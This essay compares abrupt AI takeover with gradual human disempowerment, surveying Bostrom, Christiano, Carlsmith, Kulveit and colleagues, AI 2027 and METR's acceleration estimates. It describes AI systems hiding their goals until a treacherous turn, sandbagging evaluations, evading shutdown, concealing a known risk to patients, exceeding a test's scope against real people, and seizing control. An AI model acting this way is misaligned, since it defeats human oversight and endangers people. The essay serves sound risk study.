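# Sudden and gradual AI catastrophe: how the choice of framing changes attention, policy and research

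## What "sudden" and "gradual" mean in arguments about AI catastrophe

Some researchers think that advanced AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential. They disagree about how likely this is and what it would look like. Some expect an abrupt takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humans in a short, decisive episode. Others expect gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence over the economy, culture and states step by step, without any coordinated seizure of power. On a third view, called accumulative risk, smaller AI harms weaken society until a trigger causes a collapse it cannot recover from. A law or research programme designed for one of these outcomes may do little about the others.

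In an abrupt takeover, a company might train a system that does AI research better than its staff and put it to work developing its successors. Within months the successors are far more capable than any person. They pass every test because passing gets them access to computers, money and customers. One week they use that access to lock out the people who could switch them off, and by then they control enough weapons and industry that nobody can dislodge them.

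In a gradual version, people lose control without any AI system attacking them. Firms that let AI systems decide on hiring, investment and suppliers outcompete firms that keep people in charge. Wages shrink as a share of income, governments come to depend on taxes on AI profits, and ministries and armies run on software that no official fully understands. People grow richer for a while. When a government eventually tries to reverse course, it no longer has the means, having lost them too gradually for anyone to identify the year.

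Both stories end with humans permanently unable to steer their own future.

### Existential catastrophe, alignment and power concentration

The definition of existential catastrophe above follows the philosopher Toby Ord, whose wording Kasirzadeh (2024) adopts in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*. It does not require anyone to die. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) considers a future in which living standards never fall below today's but almost all economic activity serves AI operations that mean nothing to people. The paper calls this an enormous loss of human potential, since humanity could no longer direct resources toward its own ends. Someone who thinks comfort without control is tolerable has no reason to count the milder gradual scenarios as catastrophes. Part of the dispute is therefore about values, which better forecasting would not settle.

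Alignment usually means the degree to which an AI system does what its developers or users intend. Kulveit and colleagues also apply the word to institutions, so that an economy or a state is aligned to the degree that it satisfies what humans want. They think today's economy is fairly aligned in this sense because it depends on people. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and around 60% of output pays for labour. The distinction between the two uses matters because every AI system in an economy could obey its own user while the economy as a whole stopped serving people.

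Power concentration means that a small group of humans, not AI systems, ends up in control. To a worker who has lost both job and vote, this might look much like gradual disempowerment, but some people could in principle still change course. Kulveit and colleagues note that existing debate often focuses on power concentration. They ask readers to also consider that power may pass to the AI systems themselves, because AI labour would be too fast, large and complex for its nominal owners to oversee.

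### From the intelligence explosion to "What failure looks like"

The sudden picture is the older one. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959) that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* quotes the better-known version, from a 1965 paper in which Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design still better ones, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

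Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave this idea a rough mathematical form in the book *Superintelligence* (2014). The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out the model in one line:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first human researchers supply the effort, but after a point that Bostrom calls crossover, the system itself supplies most of it. If effort then rises in proportion to the system's intelligence while recalcitrance stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance falls, intelligence grows even faster. Bostrom expected effort to rise and recalcitrance probably to fall, and concluded that going from human level to superintelligence would likely take between minutes and years, though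 it could take longer. The guide's writer did not think the argument held, and considered its most controversial step to be the assumption that growth before crossover would either already be explosive or bring crossover close.

Five years later Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher then at OpenAI, offered a different account in *What failure looks like* (2019). He set aside the "stereotyped image" of a malicious system that surprises its creators and quickly gains a decisive advantage, and told a story in two parts.

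The slow half of Christiano's account starts from the claim that trial and error works well on goals that people can measure over short periods, and badly on the rest. It is easier to reduce reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to increase someone's wealth on paper than their effective control over resources. Machine learning would widen the gap by searching through a huge number of strategies for whatever raises the measured score. Companies would still deliver profit, but eventually by manipulating consumers and capturing regulators. Investors would still own shares, but their advisers would manipulate them into thinking that their money had an impact, so even the rich would not stay in charge. For a time people could notice such failures and correct the measures, but later the corrections would become too complex for human reasoning. Some states might slow down, but they would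 rapidly fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano called this "going out with a whimper" and thought there might be no single point when people agreed that things had gone wrong.

The abrupt half of Christiano's essay concerns AI systems that come out of training with a tendency to seek influence. Training favours systems that perform well, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well, so testing cannot easily screen it out. Early on, such systems would gain influence by being useful. Their incentives would change once society depended on automation so heavily that it could not recover from many systems failing together. Christiano expected this to happen during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures could set off many more, and he called it "going out with a bang". The essay also describes a bloodless version, in which military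 leaders issue an order, nothing happens, and their attempts to respond fail in the same way.

Christiano treated the two halves as stages that could interact, with a "rapid phase transition" leading from one to the other, so the essay is hard to classify as an argument about either sudden or gradual catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues later argued that the slow process could be enough to cause a catastrophe by itself, even if no AI system ever sought power in a coordinated way.

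### Four meanings of speed

People who call an AI catastrophe sudden or gradual may mean how fast AI capabilities grow, how fast humans lose control, how visible the change is, or how near the point of no return is.

The growth of capabilities has the largest literature. Takeoff speed is how fast AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, but people define even this narrower term differently. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* reports that when people were pressed to say what they meant by a slow or fast takeoff, their answers were often quite different from what was expected. Bostrom defined a fast takeoff as one lasting minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries. Cotton-Barratt and Ord defined a fast takeoff as months, weeks or days and a slow one as years or decades, so a three-year takeoff is moderate on Bostrom's scale and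 slow on theirs.

Christiano proposed an economic test instead, which the research group AI Impacts lists alongside Bostrom's. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, so even a "slow" takeoff by this test would be the fastest sustained growth the world economy has known.

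Christiano had smoothness in mind more than duration. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, a post on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that an early coding assistant might do 1% of the work of building the next AI, later systems 2%, 5% or 50%, and a system that matches humans at everything would do all of it. Progress therefore speeds up well before AI reaches human level. Raemon, a writer on the forum LessWrong, pointed out in *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* that a smooth takeoff may for this reason arrive sooner than a sharp one. Raemon preferred the words "smooth" and "sharp", and expected that policymakers who heard "slow" and "fast" would confuse the shape of the curve with the time remaining.

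Humans can lose control at a different pace from the growth of AI capabilities, because control depends on adoption as well as ability. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander defines a "diffusion gap" between the arrival of AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs and the point when AI actually does half of them. He gives a 25% chance that the gap is under three years and a 50% chance that it is under ten. On those estimates, capabilities could quickly pass human level while offices, courts and ministries took most of a decade to hand over their work. By contrast, in the abrupt half of Christiano's account, capabilities and delegation grow over years and the final loss of control is quick.

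How visible the danger is also varies separately. Kulveit and colleagues expect rapid growth and apparent prosperity to mask a shift in economic power. Christiano thought educated people would have real reasons to doubt that anything was wrong. An abrupt takeover could be just as hard to see coming, because the dangerous systems would behave well until then. Christiano suggested that a society good at catching small failures might get no medium-sized warning.

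The point of no return is the moment after which humans can no longer reverse the outcome. In a short post, *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) argued that this moment might come years before AI systems hold visible political power. In one example, a superhuman system is still contained, but nobody knows how to align it, rival developers will soon build and release their own, and there is no time to persuade them of the danger. Conquest might take years from there, but the outcome is already fixed. In another example, weak AI systems earn so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down. In a third, AI persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously.

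Christiano described a similar trap on the podcast AXRP (2021), imagining a world with 100 billion AI employees. Once people have delegated that much work, the system could stop anyone from undoing the change, and almost everyone "doing anything in the world" would oppose undoing it.

Kasirzadeh quotes Ord's description of a catastrophe as "a single decisive event" to show that the conventional view expects something abrupt. Yet in a passage that Kokotajlo quotes, Ord says to focus on the time when people can still act rather than the time when the event happens. A decisive moment in this sense, when people lose the ability to act, could come in the middle of a slow process, on a day when nothing dramatic happens. Kokotajlo also allows that people could lose their influence gradually over several years.

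Planning depends on how warning time compares with response time. Warning time is the time from when people recognise a hazard to its point of no return, and response time is the time from when they recognise it to an effective remedy. A slow process recognised late can leave less warning time than a fast one recognised early.

The four kinds of speed can combine in many ways, among them these:

| Scenario | Capability growth | Transfer of control | Visibility | Point of no return |
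|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrupt takeover | Fast | Days or weeks | Low until the seizure | At the seizure or earlier |
| Fast capabilities, slow adoption | Fast | Gradual, over years | High, but looks like ordinary automation | Somewhere during adoption |
| Gradual disempowerment | Incremental | Gradual | Low, because prosperity masks it | Unmarked, possibly early |
| Cascade of automation failures | Incremental | Slow delegation, then a sudden break | High at the break | Once society cannot recover from a joint failure |
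| Contained superhuman system with rivals close behind | Fast | Possibly years | Low outside the laboratories | Already past |

A "gradual" catastrophe can still be quick by ordinary standards. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, says in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that the process is gradual only compared with the usual takeover story and may take just a few years. He cites the writer Benjamin Todd's figure of perhaps five to ten years, and thinks the point of no return could come sooner. He also quotes a researcher known as Davidad, who put human extinction 10 to 20 years away but an irrecoverable loss of control only one to five. These are informal judgements made without calculation, and they may well be wrong. If they are roughly right, a gradual loss of control could be complete within one five-year parliamentary term. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence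 Explosion* similarly predicts that AI-driven change in general will require decisions far faster than human institutions were built to make them.

So a fast takeoff is weak evidence against gradual disempowerment. The speed of takeoff is also far from settled. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra asks how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, would fit into one calendar year after AI had automated all of science's intellectual work. On the fast view, centuries of progress would arrive within months or even days of the first vastly superhuman AI. On the "slow" view, the world would still become unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all.

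### Framing as a model and framing as a message

The word "framing" is also ambiguous. It can mean a model of how events would unfold, which is judged by whether it is true. It can also mean a message that presents a risk to an audience, which is judged by whether people pay attention, understand or act. A film about robot soldiers might win votes for a useful law even if nothing like its story ever happens, while an accurate lecture on badly chosen measures might attract few people.

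According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the International AI Safety Report of 2026 lists possible loss of control under malfunctions, and lists risks to human autonomy and effects on the labour market under systemic risks. An abrupt takeover fits easily into the malfunctions category. Gradual disempowerment is closer to the systemic risks category, although it would also end in a loss of control.

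Some readers misunderstood Christiano's essay. In the comments, the researcher Carl Shulman complained that its phrasing led readers to imagine a future in which no robot armies seize control, and cited a Vox article that had read it that way. Christiano agreed that there had been a miscommunication about the end state, and added that the slow phase might look brief to an onlooker, with a robot takeover following perhaps a year or so later. Christiano had stressed the slow phase partly because of a claim about the world, that this phase held the last chance to change course. Christiano was also worried about the audience, and thought readers who pictured killer robots would underestimate how hard alignment is. Another commenter, Wei Dai, feared that readers would remember any single vivid story as the main or only danger.

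Public statements can mix the two senses. In a *Q&A* (2026) from the Institute for Security and Technology, a policy institute, the researcher Mariami Tkeshelashvili says that loss of control is not about robots taking over but about a "gradual erosion of human oversight" already under way. The examples that follow are models in research settings that deceive evaluators or modify code to avoid shutdown. People who expect an abrupt takeover look for the same behaviours, so the examples give little reason to prefer the gradual model.

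## The case for planning around an abrupt takeover

People who expect an abrupt takeover are especially concerned about AI models that deceive their evaluators, because their argument depends on dangerous systems looking safe until they can seize control. Nick Bostrom gave the argument its standard form in *Superintelligence*. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith broke it into premises and assigned each a probability in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, wrote a much more pessimistic version, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) presents the argument as a story with dates.

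### From unintended goals to a takeover

The argument starts from the claim that a very capable system could have goals its makers never intended. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, in Kasirzadeh's summary, holds that intelligence and final goals vary independently, so great ability could go with almost any aim. This shows only that a bad combination is possible, but Yudkowsky and Soares give a reason to expect one. Developers adjust billions of numbers in a modern AI system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing goals into it, and many different goals could produce the same scores. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with human evolution, which favoured a taste for sugar because sugar carried energy, yet humans now make sweeteners that contain no energy.

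*AI 2027* describes a more specific mechanism. A fictional company, OpenBrain, trains a system called Agent-4 mostly to succeed at difficult tasks, with a small part of the training aimed at honesty. Outside a narrow set of questions with checkable answers, the training does not distinguish honest claims from those that only look honest, so Agent-4 learns to succeed and to look good.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon objected in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (2022) that this reasoning relies on two different notions of intelligence. They argued that a system that pursues one aim without questioning it may lack the general intelligence needed to outwit humanity. Defenders answer that a system could understand every objection to its goal and still have no motive to change it. That seems logically correct, but it doesn't establish how often training would produce such a system.

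A system with almost any goal has reason to stay switched on and acquire resources, because both would help it achieve that goal. Bostrom called this instrumental convergence. In his best-known example, a superintelligence whose only goal is to make paperclips kills the people who might switch it off and turns their bodies into paperclips, without malice. Carlsmith limited the argument to systems that make and carry out plans, and that understand the world well enough to see what they could gain from power. A system that only answers single questions would be much less concerning.

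A system that wants power and understands its situation also has reason to hide its aims. Its developers will retrain it or shut it down if it resists while it is weak, but will give it more computers, access and trust if it cooperates. In what Bostrom called the treacherous turn, the system cooperates until resistance would succeed, and then resists. Testing cannot easily screen out such a system, as Christiano also argued.

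The change comes when the system has a decisive strategic advantage, Bostrom's term for a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the whole world. A company or a government could also hold such an advantage, which would result in power concentration. An AI system might gain this advantage by earning or stealing money, breaking into computers, deceiving people into working for it and designing weapons. Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know which method it would use. They compare the contest to a game against a strong chess program, where a spectator cannot predict the moves but can predict the winner. But a chess program has complete information about the board and needs no materials, while a system plotting against a government would have to run experiments, build things and avoid discovery. A large enough advantage in intelligence might overcome those limits,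 but nobody knows how large it would have to be.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly that there would be no second attempt at controlling an AI strong enough to take over. Engineers usually learn from failures, but if safety methods failed on such a system, no one would be able to fix them. Developers can test those methods beforehand only on systems too weak to take over. A weak system has no reason to attempt a takeover it would lose, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how a stronger one would behave.

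Carlsmith's numbers show how much turns on a few of these claims. They cover the period to 2070, and each assumes that the ones before it hold:

- 65% that people can build systems of the relevant kind
- 80% that they have strong incentives to do so
- 40% that safe versions are much harder to build than dangerous ones that still look attractive to deploy
- 65% that some of the dangerous ones seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage
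- 40% that this grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power
- 95% that such an outcome is an existential catastrophe

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith later raised his total from about 5% to above 10%. Yudkowsky and Soares think catastrophe is close to certain if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that safe systems would be difficult to build and a 40% chance that humans would fail to contain dangerous ones. Yudkowsky and Soares would put both figures near 100%, and that change alone would raise his original total to about 32%.

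### The takeover in *AI 2027*

By September 2027 in the story, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed, so each copy does roughly a year of work every week. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because someone would eventually notice and it can gain more by staying. OpenBrain has put it in charge of the company's cybersecurity and relies on it to design the next system, Agent-5. Agent-4 plans to make Agent-5 loyal to it.

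OpenBrain's researchers come close to stopping it. An older model finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been doing badly on purpose. Other checks suggest that the copies are thinking about deception and takeover when their work gives them no reason to. The evidence is circumstantial, however, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. After a whistleblower goes to the *New York Times*, a committee of company and government representatives votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, with some quick fixes that make the warning signs go away. This version ends in human extinction in 2030 after the release of a bioweapon, according to the study notes in Knowt's *AI 2027*. In the other version, the committee votes to pause, and humans shut Agent-4 down.

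Even this standard example of an abrupt takeover lasts nearly three years from the vote to the extinction. If Kokotajlo is right that the point of no return can come long before any visible conquest, it may come on the day of the vote or within weeks of it, though the committee does not know that it is making the most important decision.

### Which steps depend on speed

Most of the argument does not require a fast takeoff. A system could acquire unintended goals over ten years of development as easily as over one, and power would be useful to it however fast development went. Hiding those goals requires that nobody can reliably read them and that the system understands enough to know when to behave. A slow takeoff might even help it by giving it longer to earn trust. The claim that there is no second attempt requires only that the system end up more capable than everyone who might oppose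 it.

Takeoff speed matters most for the decisive strategic advantage. A developer two months ahead of its nearest rival gains little from that lead in a ten-year takeoff, because the rival's system will be nearly as good, but in a six-week takeoff it can finish before the rival has started. Bostrom therefore thought that a fast takeoff would probably leave a single project in front and that a slow one would probably leave several. People who expect a slow takeoff but still fear a sudden seizure of power need to explain how else it could happen. Several systems might join forces against humans, or many might fail together, as in the half of Christiano's essay about abrupt failure.

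A fast takeoff also leaves people less time to discover that a system has been hiding something. Researchers have more chances to catch the deception in a slow takeoff, provided their methods improve at least as quickly as the system's ability to deceive them.

### Why some people put this risk first

People who give priority to an abrupt takeover usually accept that AI could do serious harm in other ways. One reason they focus on a takeover is that it could come with little warning. If the danger becomes clear only a few weeks ahead, a remedy that takes a year to prepare must already exist by then. A government that prepared for a sudden event and met a slow one would still have years to adapt, while a government that made the opposite mistake might have no usable plan. But preparation can also do harm, which weakens this argument. For example, putting advanced AI in the hands of a few closely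 guarded projects might make a takeover less likely and power concentration more likely.

Another reason to plan for an abrupt takeover is that a hostile system would search for gaps in its developers' safeguards. A safeguard that stops 99% of accidental errors could fail every time against a system that had found the other 1%, so average test results are a poor guide to how well it would hold.

Proponents also stress that nobody could undo a takeover. But irreversibility alone does not favour planning for a sudden catastrophe over a gradual one, because humans who lost their influence slowly might be no more able to regain it. The case for prioritising an abrupt takeover has to rest mainly on how little warning there would be and on the AI actively opposing human efforts to stop it.

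### The forecasts and METR's estimate

The forecast dates behind *AI 2027* have been revised in both directions. At publication in April 2025, the forecast had 2027 as the most likely year for the arrival of AI with general human-level ability, although the median dates were somewhat later. In February 2026, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the pace in the scenario. The scenario had AI scoring 85% by mid-2025 on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the prediction.

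The dates then moved closer again. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it, had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) gave medians of November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Eli Lifland. Lifland also left a one-in-ten chance that it would come after October 2070. Although the three work together and share a model, they evidently still disagree by decades about the slow end of the range.

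The largest single change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small team from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, spent eleven weeks studying whether AI was speeding up research at the AI company Anthropic. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. Scores on an index that combines many benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

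A doubling may sound modest for a theory about an intelligence explosion. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explained why it implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Overall capability is the product of training compute and the efficiency of the software, so their growth rates add:

growth in capability = growth in software efficiency + growth in training compute

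If compute grows no faster than before, software has to supply all of the extra growth. Where software used to supply half of the total, its own growth rate must triple for the total to double. Where it used to supply two thirds, its rate must rise 2.5 times. Software research in turn needs both labour and computers on which to run experiments. In a simple model that gives the two equal importance,

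rate of software progress ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute held fixed, doubling the rate of software progress takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Researchers also use up the easiest ideas sooner when they work faster. Allowing for this, Cotra roughly estimates that AI now multiplies the labour of Anthropic's researchers by about ten, close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally report. If better AI keeps making research faster, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. I. J. Good and Bostrom described this feedback, and people can now try to measure it.

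Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used METR's figures to calculate an acceleration due to AI of about 1.7 times, five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Even the most aggressive version of their own model had given less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November 2026. They all now expect that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also urged the industry to pause. Because the forecast changed this much in three months, it deserves less trust than its precision suggests, although the change was towards faster progress.

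There are good reasons to be cautious about the estimate. METR got anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier rate depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and 1.4 times when it included models from other developers. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of this evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) pointed out that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had barely changed apart from one jump. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If Mowshowitz is right, outsiders might not see a fast takeoff begin.

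The estimate also concerns tasks with clear answers, while research requires much judgement about what is worth trying. Two weeks later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's tests of public models, and some of the tests required such judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff did not consider a single AI-designed evaluation useful, and that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers find it harder to train models for this kind of work because success is hard to define or slow to confirm. If AI research continues to need human judgement at every important step, human speed will limit the feedback. But Anthropic's unreleased models may be better than the public ones METR tested, and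 Cotra's calculation implies that they already save researchers a great deal of time.

On METR's estimate, a fast takeoff is therefore more likely than it seemed in summer 2026. The estimate is not evidence about whether the resulting systems would have unintended goals or hide them. Catching a system that did may be getting harder. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), a December 2026 report for the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening, some faster than expected.

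### Would smaller failures come first?

The main objection to planning around an abrupt takeover is that smaller failures would probably come first. If progress is continuous, the first system that tries to seize power will be only slightly more capable than one that could not have tried, so it will probably fail. If many companies have similarly capable systems, those systems can help detect and resist the attempt. People in the field call a failure a warning shot if it does enough harm to alert everyone but not enough to prevent a response. On this view, a takeover is improbable because it requires every hostile system to avoid visible mistakes until one is ready to win.

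Bostrom replied that people could draw the wrong lesson from early failures. In his scenario, the first accidents happen because systems are not clever enough, as when driverless vehicles crash, and engineers fix them by making the systems smarter. By the time a system is smart enough to hide its aims, developers have decades of good evidence that smarter AI is safer, and so have reason to trust it. But the early failures were all failures of competence, so developers could learn nothing from them about a system that was competent and hostile.

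AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* addresses the objection with a story in which three American companies are almost level in the AI race. A hospital network asks one company's system to update its medication software. The system removes a safety check to make the software faster, and four patients die. Researchers then discover that the system had identified the risk of overdose but had not reported it to the engineers. This clear warning leads to protests in several states. The company withdraws the model, and Congress requires developers to submit their systems for national security tests and spends $1.5 billion on safety research. But the race continues, and the company raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety only from 4% to 9%. It retrains the system and uses the new version internally, unsure whether it has removed the problem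 or just made it harder to see.

Competition helps at first in this scenario. A rival company's system examines Agent-4 and becomes increasingly confident that it is hostile, and the president orders OpenBrain to shut it down. But by then Agent-4 has let Chinese hackers steal a copy of it and has allied itself with the leading Chinese system, which has unintended goals of its own. Agent-4 later releases itself publicly and offers its help to dozens of governments that fear American dominance. Competing AI systems would check one another only if they gained more from exposing a rival than from making a deal with it. Its writers already found a takeover plausible and chose how everyone in the scenario would behave, so it shows how a warning could fail, but not that this is likely.

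Small failures have already happened. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes one at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which published the paper. During a test of hacking ability, AI agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. The institute reported this in August 2026 as one of several such incidents across the sector. It paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and reviewed their design, and it resumed most of its work by the start of October. People who expect continuous progress can fairly cite these quick repairs after a minor failure as the process working, though those who fear a takeover can answer that the repairs made the tests more secure while the wider race to build more capable agents continued.

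How people respond to a warning event depends more on what they think it means than on what happened. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes this point about AI in general, using the example of a bank that fails because its customers wrongly believe it is failing. The same incident could lead to a ban, a new monitoring tool or a week of headlines. Jedlička also argues that merely expecting very powerful AI could set off sudden social upheaval before the technology arrives, which might produce a much stronger response than either side of this dispute assumes.

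The incidents of 2026 are evidence that there will be some warning, but much weaker evidence that warnings will lead to enough action in time. An institute can repair its own tests in two months, but a law or a treaty usually takes far longer. In February 2026 Kokotajlo's median estimate for the time from full automation of coding to superintelligence was about one year, and Lifland's was about two. On either estimate, a government that waited for a clear warning after coding was fully automated would have to recognise it, agree on what it meant and put a remedy in place within one or two legislative sessions.

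## The case for planning around a gradual loss of human influence

A gradual loss of human influence might come with no clear warning, because it does not require any AI system to attack, deceive or disobey anyone. Kulveit and colleagues set out the argument in detail in January 2025 and presented it at the machine learning conference ICML later that year. They argue that once AI makes institutions less dependent on people, those institutions could keep working efficiently while responding less and less to what people want.

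The argument has six claims:

1. Economies, governments and other large social systems broadly produce what people want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems in line explicitly, through acts such as voting and buying, and implicitly, because the systems need human labour and thought.
3. If the systems come to need people less, both forms of control weaken.
4. Where the systems already reward harmful outcomes, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
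5. The systems affect one another, so trouble in one can make the others worse.
6. If many of them drift away from people together, humans will probably lose the power to command resources or influence events, and perhaps eventually the means to survive.

Most of the argument depends on implicit control, which works even if nobody intends it. A factory owner who cares nothing for the workers must still pay them enough to turn up, and a dictator must keep the soldiers willing to obey. Explicit control is deliberate, as when voters remove a government or shoppers boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think people overlook implicit control because no society has ever been without it.

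People can be needed and still have little influence. Slave economies relied on forced labourers but gave them almost no say. Kulveit and colleagues accept that societies have revoked rights and committed genocide while depending on people. They argue only that dependence limits such abuses, because a system that fails to meet basic human needs eventually collapses, whereas one with enough AI labour might not.

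### The economy

In the US, about 60% of economic output is paid to labour and about 70% is spent by consumers. These figures are closely connected, because people get their spending money mainly from work, and businesses pay them to work because other people want to buy what they produce. For example, farmers, shippers and baristas supply coffee because it earns them a living, and they don't need to care about the customer.

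Earlier machines left this circle intact because they took over narrow tasks. A calculator does arithmetic, but a person still has to decide what to calculate and what the answer means. AI could make those decisions too, so displaced workers might find no harder job to move into. Strikes would then do employers little harm, and boycotts would matter less because participants would have less to spend. An industry that most people refused to work in could use AI instead.

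Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why businesses would replace people with AI even if few people wanted the result. A company that insists on human approval for each decision will lose business to faster rivals. Training an expert takes years, but a company can copy a trained AI system for the cost of the computers. Employers must also follow minimum-wage and safety laws and pay social security contributions for human staff, but they face few equivalent costs for AI. The expectation of automation can also encourage more of it. A student who thinks AI will soon do most legal work has less reason to study law, and a law firm that expects the same has less reason to train juniors, so skilled people become scarcer and AI becomes more attractive.

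Wages might not give much warning. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise during the early years of automation and collapse before it is complete. This can happen because automating some tasks at first makes the remaining human tasks more valuable, but eventually too few are left to keep everyone in well-paid work. If the model is right, workers could be earning more than ever shortly before they lose their bargaining power.

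### Culture and the state

Kulveit and colleagues treat culture as a contest between ideas, habits and works of art that spread from person to person. Many spread because they help the people who adopt them, as a good recipe or a way of settling disputes does. Others spread because of human weaknesses, but an idea that ruins its followers tends to disappear along with them. AI could weaken that limit, because AI systems can write, recommend and respond to material without human involvement. They can also test far more variations than people, and might find addictive or extreme ones before society learns to resist them.

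Kulveit and colleagues give the example of "Sydney", a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about it, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Other companies' models will now imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The researchers say the harm has been small. Sydney also spread largely through people who found it fascinating, so the example does not yet show a culture developing without people.

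People also have reasons to let AI into their personal lives. Few have friends with unlimited patience and affection, which AI companions can offer at any hour. As more conversation and entertainment pass through AI, anyone who avoids it will miss more of what others are talking about.

States have depended on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historical sociologist Charles Tilly in arguing that this dependence pushed rulers to share power. A government that needed skilled workers and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. They add that South Korea and Taiwan invested in education under authoritarian rule and became democracies about two generations later. This dependence also protects people in a crisis, because soldiers and police officers can refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Automated forces might carry out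 such an order, and AI surveillance could let a government stop a protest before it started.

Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on AI profits with a rentier state, which lives on income such as oil revenue and depends less on its citizens. A government that doesn't need to tax people has less reason to listen to them, and people who pay no tax tend to take less part in politics. The government can also use its income to keep the elite and the army loyal. Oil wealth doesn't always weaken democracy, however. Norway became a major oil producer and remained a democracy, probably in part because its democratic institutions were already strong, which is encouraging for today's democracies. But every oil state still needs people to serve as soldiers, police officers and clerks, so a state run by AI could depend on its citizens less than any oil state has.

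### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Relative disempowerment means that people keep their wealth, and may even grow richer, but have a shrinking share of influence. Absolute disempowerment means that they struggle to meet basic needs or lose basic freedoms, although the economy around them is rich. Kulveit and colleagues describe both outcomes for each system:

| System | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
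|---|---|---|
| Economy | People live well on dividends or state payments, but AI makes most economic decisions | AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials |
| Culture | Human art flourishes at the margins, while AI produces most of what people read and watch | People cannot follow the culture around them, and AI systems manipulate them for unrelated ends |
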